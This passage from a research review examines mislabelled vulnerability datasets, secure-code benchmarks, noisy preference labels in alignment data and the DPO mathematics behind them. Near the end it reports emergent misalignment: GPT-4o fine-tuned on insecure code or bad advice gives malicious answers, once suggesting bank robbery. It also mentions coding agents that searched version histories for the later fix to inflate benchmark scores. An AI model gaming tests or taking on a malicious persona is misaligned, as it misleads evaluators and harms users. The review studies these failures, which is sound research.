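| UltraEdit | 75.0% | 58.5% |
| DEFER | 70.2% | 53.2% |
| CoSec | 71.2% | 57.5% |

Even the original models score about 16 points lower on the other types, so difficulty could also explain much of SVEN's drop. DINM's gain falls from 7.5 points to 3.5.

UltraEdit's gain on the other types comes almost entirely from two of the six models, and the larger of these two gains may not be a real improvement. At the highest temperature, UltraEdit raised CodeGen's security rate on these types from 54.9% to 78.9%, but the share of ordinary programming problems that the model solved on the first attempt fell from 14.0% to 2.5%. CodeGen may have written fewer recognisable flaws because it could barely write a working program.

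These test sets are small as well. Llama 3.1-8B had a security rate of 68.6% on the familiar types at the lowest temperature, but the 95% confidence interval across scenarios runs from 44.0% to 93.2%. Comparisons between methods are more precise than this because every method gets the same prompts, but a loss of a few points from mislabelled training pairs would still be hard to establish with only 24 prompts. Fu and colleagues report narrow margins of error, often about one point, but these reflect only the variation between repeated runs on the same prompts.

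### Scores for repaired code

In a repair test, the model has to fix a vulnerable function. Researchers often can't run the repaired code, so they report the share of repairs that compile, or a score called CodeBLEU that measures how similar the repair is to the programmer's own fix. *Metrics Failure in LLM-Based Code Vulnerability Repair* (Nepal, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) tested both measures on 203 Big-Vul functions, using three open models with 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters.

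An unchanged copy of the vulnerable function had a CodeBLEU score of 0.775, while the models scored between 0.463 and 0.675. A fix usually changes only a small part of a function, so the vulnerable version closely matches the fixed one.

The compile rate depended heavily on the set-up. Setting the compiler to accept an older version of C raised the rate for DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B from 3.3% to 8.9% with the same repairs. Some of the failures came from Big-Vul. Between 15% and 19% of failures involved functions with no return type, which modern C requires, and in nearly all of these the return type was already missing in the dataset.

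When the researchers let a model retry after seeing the compiler's errors, its compile rate rose from 3.9% to 9.4%, but in some of the new successes the model had replaced the function with an empty declaration. The researchers also ran the analyser Semgrep on 9,131 repairs. It flagged none of them, largely because it accepts code that it can't parse, so a security rate based on Semgrep would have been 100%.

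Nepal and colleagues tried a score that compares only the changed lines. An unchanged copy gets zero, but a function that does nothing except return 0 averaged 0.22, about as much as the real models (0.21 to 0.28). Big-Vul's label errors also affect any comparison with the programmer's fix, because a model gets credit for reproducing a clean-up that had nothing to do with security. Nepal and colleagues didn't run any of the repaired programs, so they can't tell which ones removed the flaw.

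### Tests that run the code

Newer benchmarks run the finished program and test whether it is secure. *BaxBench*, from 2025, attacks web applications written by language models. The best model at the time, OpenAI's o1, wrote correct code for 62% of tasks. On average, the attacks succeeded against about half of each model's correct programs.

*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents SusVibes, a benchmark that gives AI agents 200 requests to add features to real open-source projects. Human programmers introduced a vulnerability when they first carried out each request. SWE-Agent, using Claude Sonnet 4, produced working code for 57% of the requests, but only 11.8% of its solutions were secure. With hints about the type of weakness to avoid, the share of secure solutions rose by only about 3 points, and the share of working solutions fell by as much as 7.

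Endor Labs, which sells software security tools, runs a public leaderboard based on SusVibes. Some agents searched a project's version history for the later fix, a form of leakage. Endor Labs' post *Is AI Coding Safe?* describes checks added to detect this and correct the scores. The table combines results from that post, Endor Labs' *AI Code Security Benchmark*, and Hyrax (2026), a company blog that reports Endor Labs' results from June 2026.

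| Model, with agent where given | Works | Works and is secure | Secure share of working solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.3% | 7.8% | 14% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Cursor | 73.7% | 13.4% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4, Codex | 62.6% | 17.3% | 28% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 59.8% | 19.0% | 32% |
| GPT-5.5, Cursor | 84.9% | 24.0% | 28% |

Endor Labs' scores don't support its conclusion that over 80% of code from language models introduces vulnerabilities. With GPT-5.4, for example, 17.3% of solutions passed both kinds of test, 45.3% worked but were insecure, and the other 37.4% didn't work, which doesn't necessarily make them vulnerable. The tasks are also unusually hard to do securely, since the original programmers' code was insecure in every one. The scores therefore don't estimate how often AI agents write insecure code in general. *SecureVibeBench*, by Chen, Huang and colleagues, also recreates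 situations in which programmers introduced flaws, with 105 tasks in C and C++.

*AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports on a study by Ilya Kabanov that used SusVibes and a benchmark of shorter code samples. The four models tested (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro) solved 83% to 95% of tasks, but only 24% to 36% of their answers both worked and avoided the security flaw being tested. Adding a threat model before coding and a security review afterwards raised this share to between 47% and 56%, at four to five times the computing cost. Checkmarx, another security company, funded the study and said it did not design the tests or influence the conclusions. Both Checkmarx and Endor Labs have a commercial interest in evidence that AI-written code is insecure.

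In several cases Kabanov examined, the model's plan included the right defence but its code left it out. Some insecure code therefore doesn't come from a lack of security knowledge, and cleaner training examples might not prevent it. The developers of these models don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't tell how much mislabelled code contributes to the low scores.

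## Which ways of cleaning vulnerability data work, and what do they cost?

Researchers clean mined datasets by applying rules to the commits, having a language model or an expert review each change, or running the code. All of these methods can raise label accuracy, and the reported accuracy of the best automated ones is close to that of careful hand inspection. But they achieve this by discarding many genuine vulnerabilities along with the errors, and the discarded vulnerabilities differ from those kept.

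### The evidence ladder

In their survey, Nong and colleagues rank evidence on an "evidence ladder" that runs from a claim that code has a flaw to a demonstration of the flaw. The table applies the ladder to `read_name`, the function with the missing length check.

| Evidence | For `read_name` | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public record | The type CWE-787 | Somebody assigned a category | Everything about the code |
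| Labelled code | The function, marked "vulnerable" | Somebody considers it vulnerable | Which line is at fault, and whether the label is right |
| Patch | The added length check | A developer changed this code to address the flaw | Whether every changed line matters for security |
| Triggering input | A message whose first byte is 200 | The overflow happens in the tested set-up | Whether other inputs also cause it |

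A written explanation of the flaw, whether from an expert or a language model, doesn't make the label better verified, because it gives reasons for a judgement without showing that the judgement is correct.

Stronger evidence usually takes more work to obtain, although a patch takes less work than an expert's explanation. Nong and colleagues cite a benchmark whose makers processed about 2,500 sources and 448 CVEs to produce 23 working exploits. In the survey, 23 of the 24 executable datasets have independently checked labels. Nong and colleagues concede that their definitions of quality partly explain why executable data score so well.

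### Two rules about commits

The easiest way to clean a dataset is to keep only the commits that leave little doubt about which function was vulnerable. Ding and colleagues built PrimeVul with two such rules. The one-function rule labels a function vulnerable if it is the only one that a security-related commit changed. The NVD rule labels a function vulnerable if the NVD's description names the function, or names a file in which the commit changed no other function.

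If the commit that fixes `read_name` also renames it, the five functions that call it change too, so the one-function rule excludes the commit. The NVD rule keeps `read_name` if the NVD description names it, and doesn't label the callers vulnerable. A commit is left out if none of its functions satisfies either rule.

Both rules work only if the commit fixed a security flaw. An ordinary bug fix that changes one function would pass the one-function rule. Ding and colleagues excluded Devign from PrimeVul because so many of its commits were not security fixes. The rules also discard most flaws whose fix changes several functions. PrimeVul has 6,968 vulnerable functions from 6,827 commits, or about one per commit, whereas *ChainVul* found that 40.8% of fixes changed several functions.

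Ding and colleagues checked 50 functions labeled by each rule and judged 86% of the labels correct under the one-function rule and 92% under the NVD rule. The margins of error are about 10 and 8 percentage points, so the difference could be chance. Gao and colleagues judged PrimeVul less accurate, tracing more than a fifth of a sample to patches that did not fix a security flaw.

*A Function-level Dataset of Vulnerable and Fixed Source Code* (Viszkok and Hegedűs, 2026) applied the same two rules to JavaScript and TypeScript. The number of functions labelled vulnerable fell by 78%, from 9,632 to 2,079, while the number of commits fell by only 39%. The same stage also relabelled functions that a commit had merely moved or reformatted, but this removed only 12 vulnerable functions from the final set and added 17 others.

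### Grading labels instead of discarding them

*Beyond the Diff* (Ouchebara and Dupont, 2026) uses similar evidence to grade labels. Its dataset, VulSpot, has 503,332 functions in 21 programming languages, including 28,334 labelled vulnerable, and an automated process adds new CVEs every month. Simple rules assign each vulnerable label to one of three confidence tiers without using a language model.

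| Tier | Rule | Share in C and C++ | Share in all languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | The commit changed only this function, or the CVE description names it | 81% | 61% |
| Medium | The commit changed several files, and this is the only changed function in its file | 17% | 36% |
| Low | Several functions in the file changed, and the commit message names this one | 3% | 3% |

VulSpot does not label a changed function vulnerable if other functions in the same file also changed and neither the CVE description nor the commit message names it.

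Keeping only the high tier would discard about a fifth of the C and C++ labels. Three quarters of the vulnerable C and C++ functions come from the Linux kernel. In a version of the dataset that limits the number of recent kernel flaws, the high tier's share falls to 67%, so the same filter would discard a third of the labels. Strict filtering would therefore increase the kernel's share of the dataset.

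Experts have not yet audited Ouchebara and Dupont's tiers, so "High" means only that a label satisfies a rule. However, PrimeVul's results suggest that such labels are usually right.

VulSpot also marks where in a function the flaw is. Datasets that do this usually mark the lines that the fix deleted or altered, but this method fails when a fix only adds code. The repair of `read_name` adds one line and changes none, so the old version has no lines to mark. In VulSpot, 32.6% of vulnerable C and C++ functions have a fix that only adds code. In most of these cases the usual method marks nothing, and in the rest it marks the wrong lines, for example because the new code changed their indentation.

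VulSpot's software finds a location by grouping the added statements and following their variables back into the old code. The check added to `read_name` tests `length`, which the old function passes to `memcpy`, so the software would mark the `memcpy` line. In a real example from Ouchebara and Dupont, CVE-2017-6435, the fix only adds a check for a null pointer, and VulSpot marks the `memcpy` call that used the pointer unchecked.

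This method finds a location for 99.3% of the functions in which the usual one marks nothing, but that figure doesn't measure how many of the locations are correct. For 54.5% of these functions, the location is based on a specific pattern, such as a check and the operation it protects. For another 27.7%, it is based only on a shared name, and for 7.6% the software picks a neighbouring statement.

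### Language models as reviewers

PrimeVul's NVD rule applies only to commits with an NVD record, which most security fixes on GitHub lack. To clean commits without one, Li et al. used a language model to help build CleanVul. They first searched 5.35 million commits by keyword and found 43,029 changed functions. They read a random sample of 487 and judged only 28.7% to be real vulnerability fixes. One false match changed a computer game's rules for attacking peaceful towns.

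A simple filter first removes test code, which it recognises from file and function names. The language model then receives the function before and after the change, the commit message and the other functions the commit changed. It scores the change from 0 (unrelated to fixing vulnerabilities) to 4 (clearly related). Users can choose the minimum score to require.

| Minimum score | Functions kept | Label accuracy | Estimated share of genuine fixes kept |
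|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 43,029 | 28.7% | 100% |
| 1 | 26,518 | 43.1% | 93% |
| 3 | 8,198 | 90.6% | 60% |
| 4 | 6,368 | 97.3% | 50% |

The table omits a minimum score of 2 because the published figures for it conflict. The last column is a rough estimate derived from the other two:

share kept = (functions kept × label accuracy) / (43,029 × 0.287)

Requiring a score of 3 removes most of the errors but also about 40% of the genuine fixes. The 90.6% accuracy is uncertain by about six percentage points because only about 90 of the 487 sampled functions would have scored that high.

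Li et al. also compared five language models with human judgements of 775 changes. The researchers who labelled these changes worked in pairs and agreed with a kappa of 0.681, so the reference labels are open to dispute. GPT-4 had the highest F1, at 0.82. The other four, including the newer GPT-4o, scored between 0.71 and 0.76, so a newer model is not always a better filter. All five models are now old, and current ones may well do better.

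Prompt design also affected the results. GPT-4's F1 fell to 0.75 when the prompt asked for a yes or no instead of a score, and to 0.78 when the prompt left out the other changed functions. Removing the commit message lowered F1 only to 0.81, so the model's answers did not come only from that message.

Cleaning improved the detectors trained on the data only moderately, much as Nie et al. had found with other methods. Li et al. trained GraphCodeBERT on CleanVul and on the uncleaned collection, then tested both models on balanced sets, where guessing would score 50%. Cleaning raised accuracy from 52.2% to 62.1% on the hand-inspected pairs from SVEN, but only from 52.4% to 54.7% on PrimeVul.

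### Three roles for a model

For the TitanVul dataset, many of the same researchers used three language-model agents to do the review. Li, Bui and colleagues began with 304,726 pairs from seven datasets, including CleanVul. They removed two thirds of these before the agents' review, because the pairs were duplicates or had identical "vulnerable" and "fixed" versions.

An agent called the Auditor reads the code change, the commit message and the weakness type, then argues that the change is or isn't a genuine security fix. The Critic looks for weak evidence and mistakes in the Auditor's analysis. The Consensus agent weighs both and scores the pair from 0 to 3. After this review and the removal of more duplicates, 38,548 pairs remained. Human reviewers judged that 94% of them correctly represented a vulnerability and its fix.

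The Critic catches fewer of the Auditor's mistakes if it tends to make the same ones. Suppose each agent, working alone, would wrongly accept 20% of the bad pairs. If their errors are independent, only 4% of the bad pairs get past both. If the same features mislead both agents, the figure could be close to 20%. For two agents that run on the same model and read the same commit message, it is probably somewhere in between.

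Errors that get through become labels, and they probably follow a pattern because a model tends to misjudge similar changes in similar ways. The experiments on label noise suggest that patterned errors do more harm than random ones. A model's false rejections are harder to notice because the rejected functions are no longer in the dataset.

Li, Bui and colleagues tested TitanVul on BenchVul, which had gone through a similar filter, so the test could miss both problems. Flaws that models systematically fail to recognise would be scarce in both the training and the test data. Ouchebara and Dupont report that language models wrote 82% of BenchVul.

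The later version of the TitanVul study scores the real and synthetic examples separately, which partly addresses this concern. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters had an accuracy of 0.881 on the real examples after training on TitanVul, compared with 0.493 after training on Big-Vul. Training on TitanVul also gave the model its best results on the synthetic examples. The advantage therefore doesn't come only from recognising code written by language models, although the real examples had also passed the filter.

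### Expert review and execution

People can judge the same evidence more carefully, but the audits of Devign showed that hours of expert work do not guarantee accurate labels. The labels on SVEN's pairs were much more accurate. One reason may be that He and Vechev inspected the code changes that went into SVEN, whereas the Devign reviewers judged whole commits, and every changed function was then labelled vulnerable.

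Even well-checked data have some errors. After one researcher had reviewed every pair in BenchVul, seven others examined 275 of them and accepted 92%. They rejected the rest because the vulnerability was not genuine, could not be understood from the function alone, or was assigned the wrong type.

Careful review is also hard to scale. Checking all of PrimeVul's vulnerable functions at the pace of Risse and colleagues would take about 3,500 hours. Running the code with an AI agent takes much less work but leaves many labels uncertain. *VulValidate* resolved conflicting labels and removed exact duplicates before releasing a dataset that contained 15,890 distinct functions with confirmed flaws.

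| Dataset | How its makers selected the labels | Functions labelled vulnerable | Label accuracy in samples | Work involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devign | Experts reviewed commits | About 12,500 | 24% to 80% | 600 expert hours |
| SVEN | Experts inspected code changes | 803 (1,606 programs with the fixed versions) | 94% | Manual inspection of every pair |
| PrimeVul | Two commit rules | 6,968 | 86% and 92% | Automatic rules |
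| VulSpot | Commit rules with confidence tiers | 28,334 | Not yet audited | Automatic rules |
| CleanVul, score of 3 or more | Keywords and a language model | 8,198 | 90.6% | A model review of each change, except test code |
| TitanVul | Three language-model agents | 38,548 | 94% | Three agents' work on each pair |
| VulValidate's release | An agent ran the code | 15,890 | 90% to 92% | About $60,000 for the whole audit |

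The accuracy figures measure different things, so they don't form a ranking. CleanVul's reviewers asked whether a change fixed a vulnerability, while those of *VulValidate* asked whether the evidence from a run supported the agent's verdict. In most rows, the people who built the dataset or method also judged the sample, but other teams checked Devign and SVEN.

How much effort cleaning takes also depends on earlier work. PrimeVul's rules take almost no effort to apply because analysts had already written the NVD descriptions and other researchers had collected the commits. Rules are the obvious first choice for anyone with similar records. A language model is most useful where no such records exist, as with CleanVul's commits.

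### What strict filtering leaves out

The main objection to strict filtering is selection bias, because the examples that remain are not typical of vulnerabilities in general. Filtering by commit rules favours flaws that a programmer could fix in one place or that somebody documented in detail. Filtering with a language model favours flaws the model can recognise, and filtering by execution favours flaws that an agent can trigger and a tool can observe.

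Cleaning can discard many genuine examples. DiverseVul has 18,945 functions labelled vulnerable, of which about 11,400 are genuine if its label accuracy is 60%. PrimeVul draws on DiverseVul and three other datasets but has only 6,968 functions labelled vulnerable. Even if all of these were genuine and came from DiverseVul, PrimeVul would be missing more than 4,000 of DiverseVul's genuine examples, though some of those may be duplicates.

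Audits of label accuracy usually miss the genuine fixes that a filter discards, because they sample only the functions it kept. CleanVul is an exception because it sampled before filtering, so readers can estimate the share of genuine fixes that survived.

Filtering can do more harm by removing particular kinds of flaw than by shrinking the dataset. In VulSpot's C and C++ data, fixes that only add code account for 42.3% of the memory leaks but only 18.5% of the integer overflows. If researchers drop every function with such a fix, they remove a much larger share of the leaks than of the overflows. A detector trained on the remaining data has fewer leaks to learn from, and a test set filtered the same way would hardly reveal its weakness at finding them.

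Defenders of filtering can reply that unfiltered data are biased too, because a commit that changes fifty functions counts fifty times as much as a commit that changes one. They can also argue that some discarded examples would do little to train a detector, because no single function shows the flaw. But the second argument doesn't apply to a function that contains the whole flaw and was discarded only because the same commit changed other functions.

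Detectors trained on the filtered datasets CleanVul and TitanVul also did better on separate test sets than those trained on the larger, uncleaned collections. But SVEN covers only nine types of weakness, and BenchVul includes only flaws that can be understood from one function, so these tests don't measure how much filtering harms the detection of other flaws. For code-writing models, the comparison of strict and loose training sets found no significant difference in security.

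Strict filtering is therefore easier to justify for test sets than for training sets. A wrong test label directly distorts the score. A test set also needs far fewer examples, so its makers can discard doubtful ones and add hand-checked examples of the kinds the rules miss. In training, a doubtful example of a rare flaw may be better than none. VulSpot's tiers would let researchers train on every label while giving less weight to the less certain ones. Ouchebara and Dupont suggest this kind of weighting, but they have not trained a detector to test whether it works better than discarding the doubtful labels.

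## How common are wrong labels in alignment datasets, and how much do they matter?

Developers align general-purpose language models partly by training them on answers that people or other models have judged. Some alignment datasets label each answer, for example as safe or unsafe. Others contain pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one marked as better. Estimates of the share of wrong labels in HH-RLHF, a widely used dataset of these preference pairs from Anthropic, range from about 5% to 39%.

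Experts read the code in manual audits of vulnerability data, but audits of alignment data mostly use an algorithm or a language model to check the labels. The error rates from these alignment audits therefore depend heavily on what the algorithm or model classifies as an error.

### An early audit of harmlessness data

*Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) checked 11 sets of labels used to train harmless models. Seven came from Civil Comments, a collection of about two million online comments that people had rated for insults, threats and similar features. The other four came from conversations with AI systems, including the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF.

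Their algorithm converts each text into a list of numbers, so that similar texts have similar numbers, and assumes that similar texts should have the same label. It estimates the error rate from how often the labels of similar texts disagree, then changes the labels that look wrong. It changed 6.16% of labels on average, ranging from 2.22% for obscene comments to 15.11% for Anthropic's harmlessness data. People did not check all of these changes.

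The 15.11% figure is misleading because Zhu and colleagues split each preference pair in two, labelling the better conversation harmless and the other harmful. If both conversations were harmful, one of the new labels was wrong even if the rater had ranked them correctly. When the researchers kept the pairs together, the algorithm flagged 5.4%.

The second-highest figure, 12.36% for a set of attempts to provoke harmful answers, probably has a similar cause. The researchers cut long conversations into single exchanges and gave each one the label of the whole conversation. In one exchange labelled harmful, a user asks for help with a plan and the assistant asks what kind of help. Labelling every function in a commit vulnerable causes the same error in vulnerability datasets. The other nine sets average 4.5%.

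Training on the cleaned pairs raised the accuracy of a Llama 2 classifier from 63.7% to 70.3%, but the researchers had cleaned the test labels too. On test pairs whose labels the algorithm had not changed, accuracy rose only from 70.2% to 72.2%.

### Language models as auditors

In *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, Song, Watson and colleagues (2026) audited all of HH-RLHF (160,800 training pairs and 8,552 test pairs). For each pair, they found the 15 pairs with the most similar prompts. They then measured how likely Qwen3.5-9B was to choose the answer the human rater had preferred, first without an example and then with one of these neighbours as a worked example. They flagged a pair if the neighbours made the rater's choice much less likely, or if that choice was already very unlikely without them.

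Gemini 3.1 Pro then compared each flagged pair with the neighbour that contradicted it most and judged whether either label was reversed. It judged labels to be reversed in 32.4% of the flagged training pairs and 14.9% of a random sample. In the test set, the rates were 31.5% and 18.4%.

| Audit | Part of HH-RLHF | Judge | Labels judged wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Harmlessness pairs | Algorithm that compares similar texts | 5.4% |
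| Song and colleagues | Random training pairs | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14.9% |
| Song and colleagues | Random test pairs | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18.4% |
| *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* | Training pairs | Statistical estimate | 39.0% |

Song and colleagues collected no new human labels, so these rates depend on Gemini's judgement. When they also gave the test pairs to Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8, all three models agreed on only 48% of them. All three confirmed only 38 of the 191 errors that Gemini had confirmed. If the number of confirmed errors in the random sample fell in the same proportion, its error rate would drop from 18.4% to under 4%.

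The highest estimate comes from *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026), which also gives 47.8% for SHP but only 1.4% for PKU-SafeRLHF. Random labels would be wrong half the time, so an error rate of 47.8% would make SHP almost useless. These figures may include many pairs on which people and models simply prefer different responses. Song and colleagues found that three aligned models disagreed with HH-RLHF's test labels about 37% of the time, close to the 39%.

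Some label errors are easier to establish because anybody can check the flaw in the answer. Song and colleagues also examined HelpSteer2, in which people grade single answers from 0 to 4. They paired top-rated answers with similar answers that had received low grades, then used Gemini to check whether both had the same flaw. This confirmed a contradiction in 18 of 70 flagged pairs and 4 of 70 random pairs. The flaws included invented citations and wrong calendar dates.

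To repair the labels in HH-RLHF, Song and colleagues flipped 2,890 of them and deleted 974 pairs, then trained Qwen3.5-9B on the result. Its accuracy on the original test labels rose only slightly, from 68.45% to 68.96%, with one training run for each version of the data. But the repair affected only 2.4% of the pairs. If about 15% of the labels are wrong, most of the errors remained, so the small gain does not show that wrong labels are harmless.

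The model trained on the unrepaired data gives better evidence of robustness. It preferred the answer marked as better in 71% of clean training pairs, but in only 41% of pairs with confirmed label errors. It therefore went against most of the wrong labels, presumably because similar pairs with correct labels outweighed them.

Duplicates and leakage in safety benchmarks have received less attention than wrong labels, and published counts like those for vulnerability datasets are hard to find. One reason, according to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), is that the methods for detecting copied test questions in training data work best on exact copies and are less reliable on paraphrases. A search that finds no overlap therefore doesn't prove that a model never saw the test.

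### Mistakes and honest disagreement

A wrong label in a vulnerability dataset contradicts a fact about a program, even if that fact is hard to establish, whereas a preference label may have no fact to contradict. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a detailed answer that one user prefers and another finds too long. Neither user is mistaken, but a rater who prefers a fluent answer containing a false claim has probably made an error.

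Asking the same person again can help tell the two apart. If the answer changes, the label did not record a settled preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports such inconsistent ratings in PRISM and PluriHarms, two datasets that cover both ordinary and safety-related questions. If each rater is consistent but the raters disagree, they probably want different things. More labels would measure that disagreement more precisely but not remove it, much as *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) argues.

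Dataset makers can also make disagreement between raters look like labelling error. In Civil Comments, each comment is scored by the share of raters who called it toxic. Zhu and colleagues labelled a comment toxic if its score reached 0.3, so a comment that six out of ten raters considered harmless still counts as toxic. An algorithm that changes this label to "non-toxic" reverses the effect of the threshold rather than correcting a mistake by the raters.

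### The mathematics of flipped pairs

Many developers train on preference pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the language model without first building a separate model of what raters like. For a pair in which answer A is better than answer B, let

m = β log [P(A) / P₀(A)] − β log [P(B) / P₀(B)]

Here P is the probability that the model in training assigns to an answer, P₀ is the probability before training, and β is a setting. The margin m is positive if training has favoured A over B. The logistic loss on a correctly labelled pair is

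L(m) = −log σ(m), where σ(m) = 1 / (1 + exp(−m))

This loss keeps falling as m grows, so clean labels always push the margin upwards. If somebody swaps the label, the loss becomes L(−m), which pushes the margin down. Suppose that each label has the same chance *e* of being swapped. The average loss is then

(1 − e) L(m) + e L(−m)

Its slope is σ(m) − (1 − e), which is zero when σ(m) = 1 − e. The loss is therefore lowest at

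m = log [(1 − e) / e]

With 20% of labels flipped, this is log 4, or about 1.39. The model still prefers the better answer, but with limited confidence.

| Flip rate *e* | Margin with the lowest loss | Implied chance that A is better | Data needed, relative to clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | No limit | 100% | 1 |
| 10% | 2.20 | 90% | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 1.39 | 80% | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 0.85 | 70% | 6.3 times |
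| 40% | 0.41 | 60% | 25 times |

Random flips thus shrink the margin without reversing it, as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong. This holds for a model that averages over many similar pairs, but one that memorises individual pairs can still learn a wrong label.

The same mathematics shows why disagreement is hard to separate from error. Suppose 70% of people prefer A, and each label comes from one person. The labels will favour A 70% of the time, and a margin of 0.85 represents opinion correctly. But if everyone prefers A and 30% of the labels are mistakes, the split will be the same, so no calculation on the labels alone can distinguish the two cases. Treating the 30% as errors would discard a real minority's preferences in the first case, while accepting them would make the model's margin too small in the second.

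### Correcting for random flips

Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, changed the loss so that random flips cancel out on average. If m now means the margin in favour of whichever answer the label marks as better, their loss is

robust loss = [(1 − e) L(m) − e L(−m)] / (1 − 2e)

This works because averaging over label errors recovers L(m), the pair's loss on clean labels. The label is right with probability 1 − e, which contributes (1 − e)² L(m) − e(1 − e) L(−m) to the average before dividing by 1 − 2e. It is swapped with probability e, which contributes e(1 − e) L(−m) − e² L(m). In the sum, the L(−m) terms cancel, leaving ((1 − e)² − e²) L(m), or (1 − 2e) L(m). Dividing by 1 − 2e then gives L(m).

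The correction doesn't recover the information that the flips destroyed. For a simplified model, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues show that training needs roughly 1 / (1 − 2e)² times as much data, which gives the last column of the table above. The method also assumes that the flip rate *e* is known, below 50% and the same for every pair. In practice, developers have to choose *e* by trying several values.

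Robust DPO can work very well under those conditions. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write positive film reviews and flipped each label with a probability of 40%. Plain DPO scored 0.88 after 1,000 steps and robust DPO scored 0.99, the same as the score with clean data.

Real errors may be less random than this. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, give the example of a rater who consistently favours GPT-4's answers over GPT-3's, whatever their quality. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, tested label flips that depended on the pair's content. They scored each pair with a simple formula based on features such as answer length, then swapped the labels of the highest-scoring pairs. The table shows how often a 1-billion-parameter model ranked clean test pairs correctly.

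| Labels flipped | UltraFeedback, DPO | UltraFeedback, robust DPO | HH_Golden, DPO | HH_Golden, robust DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.2% | 70.1% | 98.9% | 96.8% |
| 10% | 61.8% | 65.9% | 93.5% | 96.7% |
| 20% | 58.6% | 61.7% | 83.5% | 87.8% |
| 30% | 55.4% | 56.9% | 73.3% | 73.7% |
| 40% | 51.9% | 47.7% | 58.6% | 56.8% |

Robust DPO did better than plain DPO when 10% or 20% of the labels were flipped, but worse at 40%. With larger models, the two methods stayed within about a point of each other at both 20% and 40%. When labels are flipped based on content, the wrong labels are concentrated among similar pairs, so there may be few correct labels on those pairs to offset them.

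Xu and colleagues' method estimates the probability that each pair's label is flipped, and it still reached 70.8% on UltraFeedback with 40% of labels flipped. The method had an advantage in this test because it uses answer length, and the simulated flips depended partly on length. Real raters' mistakes may follow patterns that nobody has thought to model.

How much flipped labels hurt plain DPO also depends on the test. *TLRS-DPO* (2026) reports that randomly flipping 20% of labels reduced plain DPO's score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general helpfulness, by 8.7%. Xu and colleagues cite an earlier finding that 10% more flipped labels can reduce a model's win rate in comparisons by 30%.

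### Why errors in mined code are different

A flipped preference pair marks the worse answer as better. Mined code produces few such pairs, because a commit meant to fix a flaw seldom makes the program less secure. More often, neither version is more secure than the other, for instance because the commit only renamed a variable. For security, the correct margin for such a pair is zero, and swapping the label would not make it more accurate.

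These errors also don't cancel out when many programmers make the same change, such as replacing an old macro with a new function. A model can learn to prefer the new function with full confidence no matter how many correct pairs the dataset contains, because the correct pairs involve other changes.

Robust DPO could make this worse. In plain DPO, the gradient weight on a pair is σ(−m), which starts at 0.5 and approaches zero as the model learns the preference. Robust DPO adds e / (1 − 2e) to this weight. With *e* set to 0.2, the weight never falls below 0.33, so the model would keep learning the new function's name long after plain DPO had nearly stopped. Flipped pairs would offset the added weight, but there are none here. This prediction follows from the formula, and experiments on mined code might show a smaller effect.

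Conservative DPO, a gentler alternative, uses the average loss (1 − e) L(m) + e L(−m) directly. If all the pairs express the same preference and *e* is 0.2, the margin stops growing at 1.39. This limits how strongly the model can learn an irrelevant preference, but it limits real security preferences equally.

### Insecure code and behaviour outside coding

The label errors discussed so far make a model worse at the task it is learning, but training on vulnerable code can also change how it behaves elsewhere. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python help, each answered with vulnerable code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect called emergent misalignment.

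According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect did not appear in two controls, one in which the training answers contained secure code and one in which they contained insecure code presented as educational. Training on insecure code is therefore not enough to cause the effect. The model seems to respond to what the examples imply about the assistant. In the harmful version, the assistant gives people dangerous code without telling them it is dangerous.

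Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025) reproduced the result at OpenAI and extended it to bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Training on correct answers in the same fields did not have this effect. When asked for ways to make money quickly, GPT-4o trained on incorrect car advice suggested robbing a bank. Insecure code caused less misalignment than bad advice. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to the model's tendency to answer with code, which their test doesn't count as misaligned.

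They also looked for the cause inside the model, using a tool that separates its internal activity into features. One feature corresponded to a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the retrained models. This fits the idea that the examples teach the model to act as a malicious character. But according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), researchers still disagree about why narrow training generalises so broadly, partly because they have tested rival explanations on different models and data.

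### How many bad examples does it take?

Every answer in the original experiment was insecure, but real datasets mix secure and insecure answers. Wang and colleagues found that the degree of misalignment depends on the share of incorrect examples.

In *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) trained GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples about code, finance, health or law, of which 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% were incorrect. They repeated each run three times. For code, the share of incorrect examples had no effect on moral alignment at any level. In the other fields, noticeable effects appeared only when more than 75% of the examples were incorrect.

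This evidence is reassuring but not very strong. Even 90% bad code had no effect, although other teams had found misalignment with 100%, so the bad examples or the test may have been too mild to show it. Ouyang and colleagues also contradict themselves about small shares of incorrect data, calling the effects of 10% to 25% insignificant in one place and describing a tenfold rise in dangerous and misaligned outputs in another.

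Two datasets with the same share of bad examples could also have quite different effects on a model. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), removing 20% of the harmful examples either reduced the misalignment rate by 5 percentage points or raised it by 10, depending on which examples the researchers removed.

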